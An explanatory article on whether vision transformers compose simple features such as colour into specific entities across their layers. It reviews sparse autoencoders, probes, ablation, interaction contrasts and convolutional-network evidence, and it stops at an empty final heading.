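# Whether vision transformers compose simple visual concepts into specific entities across their layers

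## Vision transformers and the idea of a hierarchical build-up

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers until a final component predicts what the image contains. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network already standard for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Until then, most image recognition used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process images through small sliding filters.

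One hypothesis holds that a ViT builds up from simple concepts to specific entities across its layers. Shallow layers detect simple concepts, meaning content that can be identified from a small region or a single attribute, such as a colour, a line or a texture. Deeper layers then combine these into representations of particular kinds of object. Given a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, for example, the network should detect the green colour and the round shape before it identifies the specific fruit (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 2025). This needs testing because a network could reach the right label in other ways. It might match something like a whole-apple template in an early layer, or compute "green" and "Granny Smith" in parallel, with neither feeding into the other. The hypothesis therefore contains several claims, about order, combination, dependence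 and intermediate steps, and some of them could be true while others are false.

### One image through ViT-B/16

The standard example is ViT-B/16, where B stands for the "Base" size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. It has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. It trains on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Cutting an image of height H and width W into squares of side P gives N = HW/P² patches. For ViT-B/16, this is 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, in a 14 by 14 grid.

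Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map, the same for every patch, converts them into a vector that is also 768 wide (the match is a coincidence of this model size; the Large version uses 1,024). This vector, called a patch token, represents the patch as it passes through the network. Attention alone takes no account of where a patch lies, so the network adds a learned position vector to each patch token. These position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches had similar ones after training. The network also adds a class token to the sequence, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

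A layer does two things to them. First comes attention, the only operation that moves information from one token to another. From each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all by linear maps. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all 197, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. ViT-B/16 does this 12 times in parallel in every layer, in 12 "heads" that are each 64 numbers wide, and then maps the combined result back to width 768. Second comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats each token separately: it expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and contracts it to 768 again. If z is the set of tokens entering the layer and LN a rescaling step called layer normalisation, then

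z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

and z″ enters the next layer. Some papers number the layers 0 to 11 and others 1 to 12.

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The residual replacement paper, citing *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), describes it as a "communication channel" that every component reads from and writes to. This matters for the hypothesis because information about colour that layer 1 writes can still be present in layer 12 even if no later layer recomputes it. A trace of green in a deep layer therefore doesn't prove that the layer computes anything about colour. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how much of each token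 passes straight through a layer by dividing the size of the incoming vector by the size of what the layer adds. In the first half of a ViT-B/16, the class token passed through largely unchanged while the layers added comparatively more to the patch tokens, and in the second half the pattern reversed.

After the last layer, only the class token goes to the classifier, which converts it into one score per category (1,000 for the usual ImageNet benchmark). Information the patch tokens hold about an apple can therefore affect the scores only if it reached the class token through attention in one of the layers.

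### Why the architecture leaves the order open

In a CNN, depth and complexity go together because units in deeper layers depend on larger areas of the image. A convolution computes each output from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 positions. With windows of that size, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. Real CNNs also downsample between layers, which makes this area grow faster, but a unit near the input still depends on only a small part of the image. It cannot respond to a whole apple that fills the frame, since most of the apple lies outside that area.

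A ViT has no such constraint. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) notes that self-attention can reach the full image from the first layer, so a ViT could in principle learn complex features early. A set of attention heads can also process the image locally, like a convolution, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out, but training doesn't have to produce that arrangement.

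Dosovitskiy and colleagues checked how far trained networks use this freedom by computing each head's attention distance, the average distance in the image between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by the attention weights. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) treats this distance as the transformer's counterpart to the window of a convolutional unit. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' networks, some heads in the lowest layers already drew on most of the image while others stayed close to their own patch, and the distance rose with depth. Raghu and colleagues saw the same mixture in models trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of some 300 million images. When the two largest models were trained only on ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, their lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and their accuracy was much lower. A ViT thus learns local processing in its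 early layers if it has enough data. Raghu and colleagues suspect that this local processing also helps accuracy, which is plausible, though scarce data could have independently caused both the lack of local attention and the lower accuracy.

There is still a reason to expect some ordering. The first layer has access to the whole image but can do only limited computation on it. It can compare patches only through linear functions of their pixels and positions (apart from the rescaling), average the results, and apply one nonlinear step to each token. A representation that takes several successive steps to compute therefore still needs several layers. But this argument does not determine how many steps are needed to represent a Granny Smith, or whether those steps correspond to anything a person would call green or round.

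### Four training methods

A network of this shape can learn from quite different tasks, and research on ViT layers keeps returning to four of them.

- In supervised training the network learns to predict the category label attached to each image.
- CLIP trains an image network alongside a text network, so that the two together match each picture with its caption.
- DINOv2 relies on self-distillation, in which one version of the network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, without human labels.
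- MAE, short for masked autoencoder, hides some of the patches and trains the network to reconstruct them.

Dorszewski and colleagues compared all four in versions with 12 layers, a width of 768 and the same input size. This comparison is cleaner than most, but it does not isolate the effect of the training task because the training data also differ. The supervised model learned from the labelled collection ImageNet-21k, DINOv2 from 142 million unlabelled images, and CLIP from image–text pairs from the internet. The training method seems to affect what the network represents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) found units in CLIP that responded to many kinds of Brazilian scenes, from the national flag to the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but no comparable units for countries in DINOv2.

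### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

To say that a layer "represents green", one has to identify what in the layer represents it. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single coordinate of the layer's activations. Each MLP in ViT-B/16 has 768 of these at its output. Neurons are easy to record but often hard to interpret, because many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to unrelated things. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more kinds of content than it has coordinates, so individual coordinates have to respond to more than one kind.

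If so, the better unit is a feature, a direction in activation space that responds to one kind of visual content. A direction can cut across many neurons at once. The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The widely used TopK version comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who developed it on language models from an idea of Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*:

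z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

Here x is the activation vector, and z, which earlier stood for tokens, is now the list of feature strengths. W gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The columns of V are the feature directions, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, V and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Instead of fixing k, earlier SAEs penalized the total size of z, which had the side effect of shrinking every feature's strength towards zero.

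As a toy example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the SAE has three features, with b = 0 and k = 2. The activation vector for some patch is x = (2.6, 1.8), and each feature's score is the overlap between x and that feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| round | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| striped | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.12 | 0 |

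The reconstruction is 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.0 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8), which is exact. The first neuron's value of 2.6 is the sum of 1.8 from green and 0.8 from round, but someone who looked only at that neuron could not separate the two contributions. With k = 1, the SAE would keep only green and return (1.8, 2.4), with a squared error of 1.

Real dictionaries are far larger and never exact. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the image embeddings of three vision models and varied k from 32 to 128. For CLIP on ImageNet, the standard TopK version accounted for about 78% of the variance at k = 32 and 87% at k = 128, but its features became less pure. A score of how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another fell from 0.50 to 0.42 over the same range, and from 0.35 to 0.16 for a supervised ViT. The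 features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the choice of k, and it would be a mistake to treat them as the network's own inventory of concepts. Still, in a blind comparison in the residual replacement paper, both the researchers and 16 outside participants rated SAE features as easier to interpret than neurons at every layer.

### Linear probes and ablation

A linear probe tests whether a layer encodes a property chosen in advance, such as whether an image contains something green, and it needs no dictionary. The researcher freezes the ViT, collects one layer's activations x over many labelled images, and fits a linear model such as p = σ(w·x + b), where σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new images, the layer holds the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve showing where in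 the network the property becomes readable.

Such curves are easy to over-interpret. A weighted sum of raw pixel values already roughly measures how green a picture is, so a probe can succeed before the network has computed anything. The residual stream also carries information forward, so a probe that succeeds at layer 10 may be detecting something that was already present in earlier layers. A probe can also succeed on a property that the network doesn't use.

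Ablation addresses that last gap by removing a component, or replacing it with a neutral value, and measuring what changes downstream. To do this for an SAE feature, Stevens and colleagues encode the activations, record the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, change the strength of the chosen feature, decode, add the unreconstructed part back, and compare the network's output before and after. Adding that part back keeps the SAE's own errors from mixing with the effect of the feature. In the toy case, setting green to zero turns (2.6, 1.8) into (0.8, −0.6), and the later layers run on an image representation that has lost its green component and kept its round one.

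The neutral value has to be chosen carefully. Zero may be a state that never occurs in the network's normal operation, and the damage can then reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the removed information was. Gao and colleagues encountered this problem with GPT-4. Their largest SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance relative to a baseline in which the whole residual stream was set to zero, but with the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. The residual replacement paper uses a milder intervention, replacing each feature's activation with its median over the dataset. A null result is also ambiguous. If removing "green" from one layer doesn't change the apple's score, the score may not depend on "green", or another feature that was not ablated may hold a second copy of it.

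## What the hypothesis claims and what would test it

Some papers already treat the hierarchical account of ViTs as settled. *LSA-PAST* (2026), which proposes a method for training models on new combinations of concepts over time, assigns colour, texture and simple edges to layers 1 to 4, whole objects to layers 5 to 8, and relations between objects to later layers, and it bases its method on this division. Dorszewski and colleagues are more careful. They found that colour was the main category among the labels of first-layer neurons, while objects and natural things dominated later, and concluded that ViTs seem to build up their processing much as CNNs do. The labels support a claim about the order in which concepts appear, but they don't show that the late neurons use anything the early neurons computed.

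### Four claims that can come apart

Ordering is the claim that simple concepts are prominent in shallow layers and specific entities in deep ones. Researchers test it by surveying what each layer responds to or what a probe can read from it. But a network could show this ordering without combining different parts of the image. Suppose it identifies a Granny Smith apple by the pale speckles on the skin. One patch may contain enough speckles to identify the apple, and the MLPs, which process each token separately, may need nine layers to distinguish them from speckles on other surfaces. "Granny Smith" would then appear long after "green", although no layer had combined information from different parts of the apple.

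Integration is the claim that deep layers join separate patches and attributes into a representation of one entity. Goldfarb, in *hypothesis on composition circuits in vision transformers*, describes how this might work for a grasshopper. An early attention head gathers information from the patches around a given patch, a later head moves that information into one token, and an MLP feature then responds to a combination such as a long green diagonal and a green sideways U. This is a conjecture. Goldfarb's attention maps change from local to global patterns from about layer 8, but he had not looked for the later head. A test would compare the MLP feature's response to the parts in their proper arrangement with its response to the same parts scattered.

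Dependence is the claim that the network computes entity-level features from simpler ones, so that removing the simpler features weakens the entity-level ones. Ablation tests this directly. A network may integrate information across patches without this dependence. For example, it could compute an "apple" feature from raw contrasts and hues in many patches, while using a "green" feature in layer 2 only to distinguish lawns from roads. Both features would be active on a photograph of a Granny Smith, but erasing "green" would leave "apple" unchanged.

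Under stepwise build-up, the computation also passes through intermediate levels in order, for example from curves to a round outline, then to fruit, apple and finally the variety. Dependence doesn't require this, because an MLP in layer 10 could read "green", "round" and "short stem" directly from layer 2 through the residual stream and produce "Granny Smith" in one step. Establishing build-up would require showing that removing the curves weakens the outline, and that restoring the outline alone brings the apple back. The levels need not match the layers one to one. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) point out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that people usually assume such a match without stating it, and that computing a single concept may take many layers.

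### What counts as simple, specific or composed

Whether ordering holds depends on what "simple" means, and researchers use at least four meanings. A concept may be simple because it needs few pixels, involves few attributes, is easy for a probe to decode, or is easy for people to name. "Striped" involves fewer attributes than "dog", since it is one property and a dog has many. Whether it needs fewer pixels depends on the picture. Several thin stripes fit into a 16-pixel patch, but a single stripe in a close photograph of a zebra crossing may be wider than that. "Dog" is probably easier to name, and which of the two is easier to decode depends on the network.

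These meanings of "simple" also classify some features differently in practice. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) scored a CNN's features by how early a linear probe can decode them. Sky, sea and watermarks scored as simple, and whiskers and insect legs as the most complex, even though whiskers cover few pixels and have an everyday name. Defining "simple" as "decodable in early layers" would also be circular, because simple concepts would then come early by definition. The definition above, by small region or single attribute, avoids this because it doesn't refer to the network. Whiskers are simple on that definition, so finding that a network represents them only in deep layers would be evidence against ordering.

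Dorszewski and colleagues use two further measures. The first sorts the words that label neurons into categories such as colours ("green"), textures ("woven") and objects ("violin"). The second uses a network trained on human ratings to score how complex the five images that most activate each neuron look. The images may be more complex than what the neuron detects. For example, a neuron that responds to one shade of green could get a high score because the images that activate it most are of cluttered forests.

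Specificity and complexity are separate scales. "Blue jay" is more specific than "bird", which is more specific than "animal", while complexity is how much visual structure a concept involves. The Japanese flag is highly specific but visually very simple, and a beach scene is complex but not specific. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) trained SAEs on six layers of a 24-layer CLIP model and found colours and simple textures early, objects in the middle and scenes at the end. The deepest features are more complex than the object features before them but not more specific, so this progression supports only part of the hypothesis. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, give an example from a CNN in which specificity does rise with depth. Blue jays separated from other jays only in the last layer examined.

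An entity can be a category, such as "Granny Smith", or an individual, such as the Eiffel Tower. Training a network to predict category labels does little to make it distinguish one Granny Smith from another, so a failure to represent individual apples would not count against the hypothesis, which concerns particular kinds of object.

"Composition" is ambiguous too. Kowal and colleagues use it for links between layers, as when the concepts "wheel" and "asphalt" in one layer contribute to "wheel on the road" in the next. *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations* (2025) starts from a different definition, in which the representation of a whole is compositional if it can be rebuilt from the representations of the parts. This relation between vectors could hold even if the network never computed the whole from the parts. The hypothesis requires composition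 in the causal sense, where the network does compute the whole from the parts.

### Accumulation and conjunction

Suppose a deep "Granny Smith" feature depends on "green" and "round". Under accumulation, each attribute adds evidence separately, so a green cube partially activates the feature. Under conjunction, the feature activates only when both attributes are present. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives the example of a car feature that a model might compute as "wheels at the bottom" AND "windows at the top". The feature depends on both attributes in either case, but their combination has an effect beyond their separate contributions only under conjunction.

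A researcher can separate them by measuring the deep feature's response, E, in four conditions:

E(both) − E(green only) − E(round only) + E(neither)

Epidemiologists call this the interaction contrast. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* uses it to measure whether two risk factors together raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. The numbers below are invented.

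| Behaviour of the feature | Both | Green only | Round only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly conjunctive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Pure addition | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Strict conjunction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

For the partly conjunctive feature, green alone adds 0.2 and round alone adds 0.3, so an additive response to a green, round object would be 0.5. The actual response is 0.9, and the extra 0.4 comes from having both at once. More than two features can interact this way. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) counts any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome as an interaction, and mentions patches showing a dog's ears, nose and eyes that together support the label "dog".

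The contrast depends on the scale of E. Suppose a network gives "Granny Smith" a score of −4 when neither attribute is present and adds 3 for each one. The scores are −4, −1, −1 and 2, and their contrast is 0. Converted to probabilities with the function σ from the earlier probe example, they become about 0.02, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.88, with a contrast of 0.36. The network has only added, so the apparent conjunction comes from the conversion. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that in medical data, too, whether two exposures interact depends on the scale, and an interaction on one scale may have no causal meaning. For a ViT, measuring the activation of the deep feature, or the class score before conversion, is therefore safer than measuring the final probability.

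Strict conjunction and pure addition are mechanically similar. A neuron that outputs max(0, g + r − 1), where g is 1 if green is present and r is 1 if round is present, and each is 0 otherwise, computes a strict conjunction. It outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Without the −1, it outputs 2 when both are present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, which is pure addition. The neuron sums its inputs either way, and only the offset determines whether one input is enough to activate it.

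The most systematic data on how often features interact in real networks come from language models. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer for each prompt, removed random subsets of them, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. A sum of the features' individual effects left some of the variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but often not much. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was about 2%. Adding terms for pairs of features still improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 main comparisons, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

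A small leftover doesn't rule out conjunction, although it seems to favour accumulation. If the four conditions in the table occur equally often, the interaction accounts for only 9% of the variance in the partly conjunctive row and a third in the strict conjunction. A sum of separate effects fits a strict conjunction fairly well because each attribute raises the average response. Ma and colleagues measured the model's final behaviour, so their result also doesn't directly show how one feature is built from others.

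### Three rival accounts

Three other accounts could explain why a ViT ends up with simple concepts early and entities late, or why it appears to.

Under parallel detection, the network computes "green" and "Granny Smith" along separate routes, and neither is used to compute the other. The residual stream makes this possible. Greff and colleagues describe a related view of residual CNNs, in which the network behaves like an ensemble of many shallow networks that each use a subset of the layers.

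Under gradual accumulation, many layers each add a little evidence for the entity to the residual stream. Simple features contribute to this evidence separately. There is no point at which they combine into a whole, and no sequence of distinct levels.

Greff and colleagues' own account is repeated refinement. A layer makes a rough estimate of a feature, and the similar layers after it improve that estimate without changing what the feature stands for. If A is the value the feature settles on and aₖ is the estimate after layer k, then aₖ − A should average zero over many images, and its spread should shrink with depth. On this account, "Granny Smith" could be present in noisy form in early layers and become more reliable with depth.

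The predictions below follow from the accounts in their pure forms.

| Account | Probes at each depth | Removing early "green" | Images with recombined attributes | Reuse of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical build-up | Attributes become readable first, then intermediate concepts, then the entity | Intermediate features weaken, and the entity with them | Strong response only to the right combination | Layers at different levels are not interchangeable |
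| Parallel detection | Any order, including simple before specific if the entity's route is longer | Entity unaffected | Depends on what the entity's own route detects | Deleting a layer harms only the routes that pass through it |
| Gradual accumulation | Entity becomes steadily more readable, without a jump | Entity loses a fixed amount, whether or not "round" is present | Partial responses that add up; contrast near 0 | Swapping neighbouring layers changes little |
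| Repeated refinement | Entity roughly readable early, and one probe works across several layers | Later layers partly repair the damage | No fixed pattern, but uncertain cases settle with depth | One layer applied repeatedly can replace several |

Probes distinguish these accounts poorly, because parallel detection can produce the same curve as hierarchical build-up. Removing "green" is more informative, since only parallel detection predicts no effect on the entity. Recombined images help distinguish build-up from accumulation only if the build-up involves conjunction, because a hierarchy could in principle add evidence at every level instead.

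The accounts can also be true of different parts of one network. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) found that blocks in residual CNNs can compute new representations in some places and refine existing ones in others. Greff and colleagues expect the level to change where a CNN changes the dimensions of its activations. A standard ViT keeps the same width throughout, so it has no such built-in boundaries, and a researcher has to examine the trained network to find where one level might end and another begin.

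Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, looked for these boundaries by grouping neighbouring layers with similar representations. They warn that similar representations don't guarantee similar functions, so they also swapped layers. In DINOv2, swaps within a group preserved accuracy, while swaps between groups made the model collapse. These results look like refinement within groups and a change of function between them. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) notes that Jacobs and colleagues' recurrent copies of existing ViTs still use several distinct blocks and perform worse than the originals, which leaves open whether a single repeated block could be enough.

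*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) studies a ViT that applies one layer repeatedly, so the number of computational steps no longer depends on the number of different layers. Even if one reused layer could replace many different ones, this would not refute stepwise build-up, because the same operation can have different results when its input changes. For example, a layer that joins neighbouring pieces could turn edges into curves on one pass and curves into an outline on the next. Reusing a layer therefore supports refinement only if the features also keep their meaning from one pass to the next.

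### What each kind of evidence can show

Labelled examples and probes are direct evidence for ordering. They are the weakest evidence for dependence and build-up, where gradient-based attribution is better and interventions on the network are best. Controlled images are most useful for testing integration and conjunction, and they provide the strongest evidence when combined with ablation.

With labelled examples, a person or a program names a feature after the images that activate it most. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, annotators labelled about 6,600 features from three models this way. These labels show what kinds of content appear at each depth, but not how the network computes them. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) trained SAEs on a CLIP model's activations to pure noise, then looked at which real images activated the resulting features. Features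 from early layers still matched textures and repeating patterns, and those from late layers still matched coherent high-level concepts. Labels can therefore progress from simple patterns to high-level concepts even when the SAE has never learned from a picture of an object. This progression may reflect something real about the layers, but it is poor evidence that the ViT computes with the labelled features.

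*From Edges to Depth* (2026) used probes to measure how readable object boundaries and distance from the camera were at each layer. Boundaries were most readable at layer 5 and distance at layer 8, which the paper interprets as a spatial hierarchy. The gap between these layers may be unreliable, because the paper's ablation results list the same distance error for layer 5 as for the best layer. At layer 5, removing the direction that the distance probe reads raised the average error from 0.088 to 0.229, while removing a random direction made almost no difference, so the probe's direction matters for distance. Showing that distance depends on boundaries would require removing the boundary direction at layer 5 and checking whether distance becomes harder to read at layer 8.

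Gradient-based attribution connects features across layers. Kowal and colleagues calculate whether a small shift in a layer's activations in the direction of a shallow concept brings a deeper layer closer to a deep concept. They define the strength of the link as the share of example image regions for which it does. This makes it practical to map links across a whole network, but a gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. When both attributes are fully present, slightly more green raises the output of the neuron max(0, g + r − 1) by exactly as much as it raises the plain sum g + r, so the gradient can't distinguish conjunction from accumulation. It can also miss a dependence entirely, because if either attribute is enough to saturate the response, a small change in one has no effect. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of many ablations at once,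 has the same weakness.

In ablation, the researcher makes the full change and observes the result, which is the most direct test of dependence, provided that the researcher measures the deeper feature and not just the final label. When Kowal and colleagues suppressed their concepts, accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. This shows that the concepts affect the prediction, but not that one concept feeds into another. Researchers can create the four conditions of the interaction contrast inside the network by leaving it intact, removing "green", removing "round", and removing both. The earlier cautions about unnatural states and second copies still apply.

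Tests with controlled images vary the attributes in the picture instead. For example, they might compare a green apple, a red apple of the same shape, a green cube and a red cube, all against the same background. These tests can show that a response requires a particular combination or arrangement. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) automates a similar search on existing pictures by testing pairs of image regions for non-additive effects, which takes on the order of p² runs of the model for p regions. But a positive contrast between images doesn't show how the network produced it, because the network might respond strongly to green, round things without having a separate "green" feature.

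Combining the two methods closes much of this gap. A researcher could remove the "green" feature while the network processes an image of a Granny Smith, then do the same with an image of a red apple of the same shape. If the "Granny Smith" feature is a conjunction that uses "green", its response should fall sharply for the Granny Smith image, while the more general "apple" response should remain for both. Removing an unrelated feature of similar strength would show whether the drop was specific to "green".

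## How the hierarchy was established and questioned in convolutional networks

Researchers developed most of these tests on convolutional networks, and the hierarchical account of ViTs largely comes from work on those networks. In *Thread*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) call it the original narrative of deep learning, in which each neuron composes features from the previous layer into something more abstract. The narrative had little evidence in 2012, when a CNN called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. A year later, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that researchers still had little insight into how such networks worked.

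### Receptive fields

The part of the image that a unit depends on is its receptive field. Each convolution widens it:

r_new = r_old + (k − 1) × s

Here r is the width of the field in pixels, k is the width of the filter, and s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. With 3 by 3 filters and no downsampling, s stays at 1 and each layer adds 2 pixels, so the field would be only 27 pixels wide after thirteen layers. VGG-16, a widely studied CNN, has thirteen such layers, but it also merges each 2 by 2 block of positions into one after the 2nd, 4th, 7th and 10th. Each merge adds s pixels to the field and then doubles s, so later layers widen the field much faster.

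| Convolutional layer of VGG-16 | s (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 5 |
| 4th | 2 | 14 |
| 7th | 4 | 40 |
| 10th | 8 | 92 |
| 13th | 16 | 196 |

These limits guarantee part of the ordering claim before training begins, but they are only upper limits. A unit in the last layer could still respond to a patch of colour, or to grass anywhere in the picture, so researchers had to find out what the deep units respond to.

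### Visualising the layers

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network close to AlexNet and ran its layers backwards to show which structure in an image activated a given unit. They started from one strongly activated unit and set all others in its layer to zero. Then they put each value back in the position pooling had taken it from, set negative values to zero, and applied the layer's filters in flipped form, repeating these steps until they reached the pixels. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit in a random subset from layers 2 to 5.

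Layer 2 units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 units to text and to textures such as mesh patterns. Layer 4 units were more specific to a class, responding to dog faces or birds' legs, for example. Layer 5 units responded to whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. The nine images that most strongly activated one layer 5 unit seemed to have little in common, but the visualisation showed that the unit responded to the grass behind the objects. Someone labelling the unit from those images alone would probably have missed this.

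They also trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations to recognise the 101 object categories of another dataset. Accuracy rose from 44.8% at layer 1 to 86.2% at layer 5, then levelled off. This rise supports the claim that features are ordered across layers from simple to more specific.

In a smaller experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the network's activations changed across the dogs. At layer 5, covering the left eye gave an inconsistency score of 0.069, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions, so the layer seems to represent corresponding parts of different dogs in similar ways. At layer 7 the two scores were nearly equal (0.068 and 0.073). Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may have been separating the breeds, but five dogs are too few to establish this.

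Their results also give a reason to doubt that each level needs its own layer. When they removed layers 3 and 4 and retrained the network from scratch, the share of images whose correct label was missing from the top five guesses rose only from 18.1% to 22.1%. Removing layers 6 and 7 as well raised it to 50.1%. The network needed a certain depth, but it could do without the layers that had responded to textures and dog faces, presumably because the remaining layers learned to do what those had done.

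### Counting detectors by layer

These visualisations depended on a researcher's judgement of a sample of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored every unit against 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For a unit k, they marked the pixels M where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the pixels L that carried the label for a concept c:

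IoU(k, c) = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This score is the area M and L share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04, which is lenient. If M and L are the same size, an overlap of 8% of each is enough, since 0.08 / (2 − 0.08) ≈ 0.042. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold affected the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

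*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives counts for an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Three people described each unit, and other raters checked the descriptions. The counts below cover the units whose descriptions passed this check.

| Kind of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
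| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Described units / all units | 57/96 | 126/256 | 247/384 | 258/384 | 194/256 |

Colour units fall from 63% of the described units in layer 1 to 6% in layer 5, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. This is clear evidence of an ordering, but the concepts don't progress step by step from simple to complex. Textures are most numerous in layer 4, and parts become common only in layer 3, the same layer as objects, where object units outnumber part units by eight to one. If the network assembled objects from parts a person would name, we would expect more part detectors, and in earlier layers.

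The automatic labels were least reliable in the shallow layers. Raters accepted 37% of them in layer 1 and 71% in layer 5. A label can also name a more complex concept than the unit detects. In an early layer of another network, "cat" was the best match for a unit that appears to detect left-facing whiskers.

The match between units and concepts comes from training and isn't just a result of having over a thousand concepts to choose from. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 coordinates of layer 5, which preserves all the information but mixes the units, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Classification doesn't depend on this match, however. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on a rotated representation, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation.

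The concepts that appear in the top layers also depend on the training task, since depth alone is not enough to produce object detectors. Networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles or track moving objects, had many texture detectors in layer 5 and relatively few object detectors.

### From labels to dependence

These results don't show whether the network uses its detectors. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this by ablation in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts peaked at 25 two layers earlier, which fits the expected order slightly better than the AlexNet counts do.

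They then set chosen units in the last convolutional layer to zero and measured how well the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50%. Removing the four most important of the 512 units, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the damage was specific to ski resorts. With only those 20 units left in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The other 364 classes gave similar results.

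This shows that, in the final stage, the scene label depends on object detectors, but not that the snow unit is computed from white patches or smooth textures detected in earlier layers.

### Reading circuits from the weights

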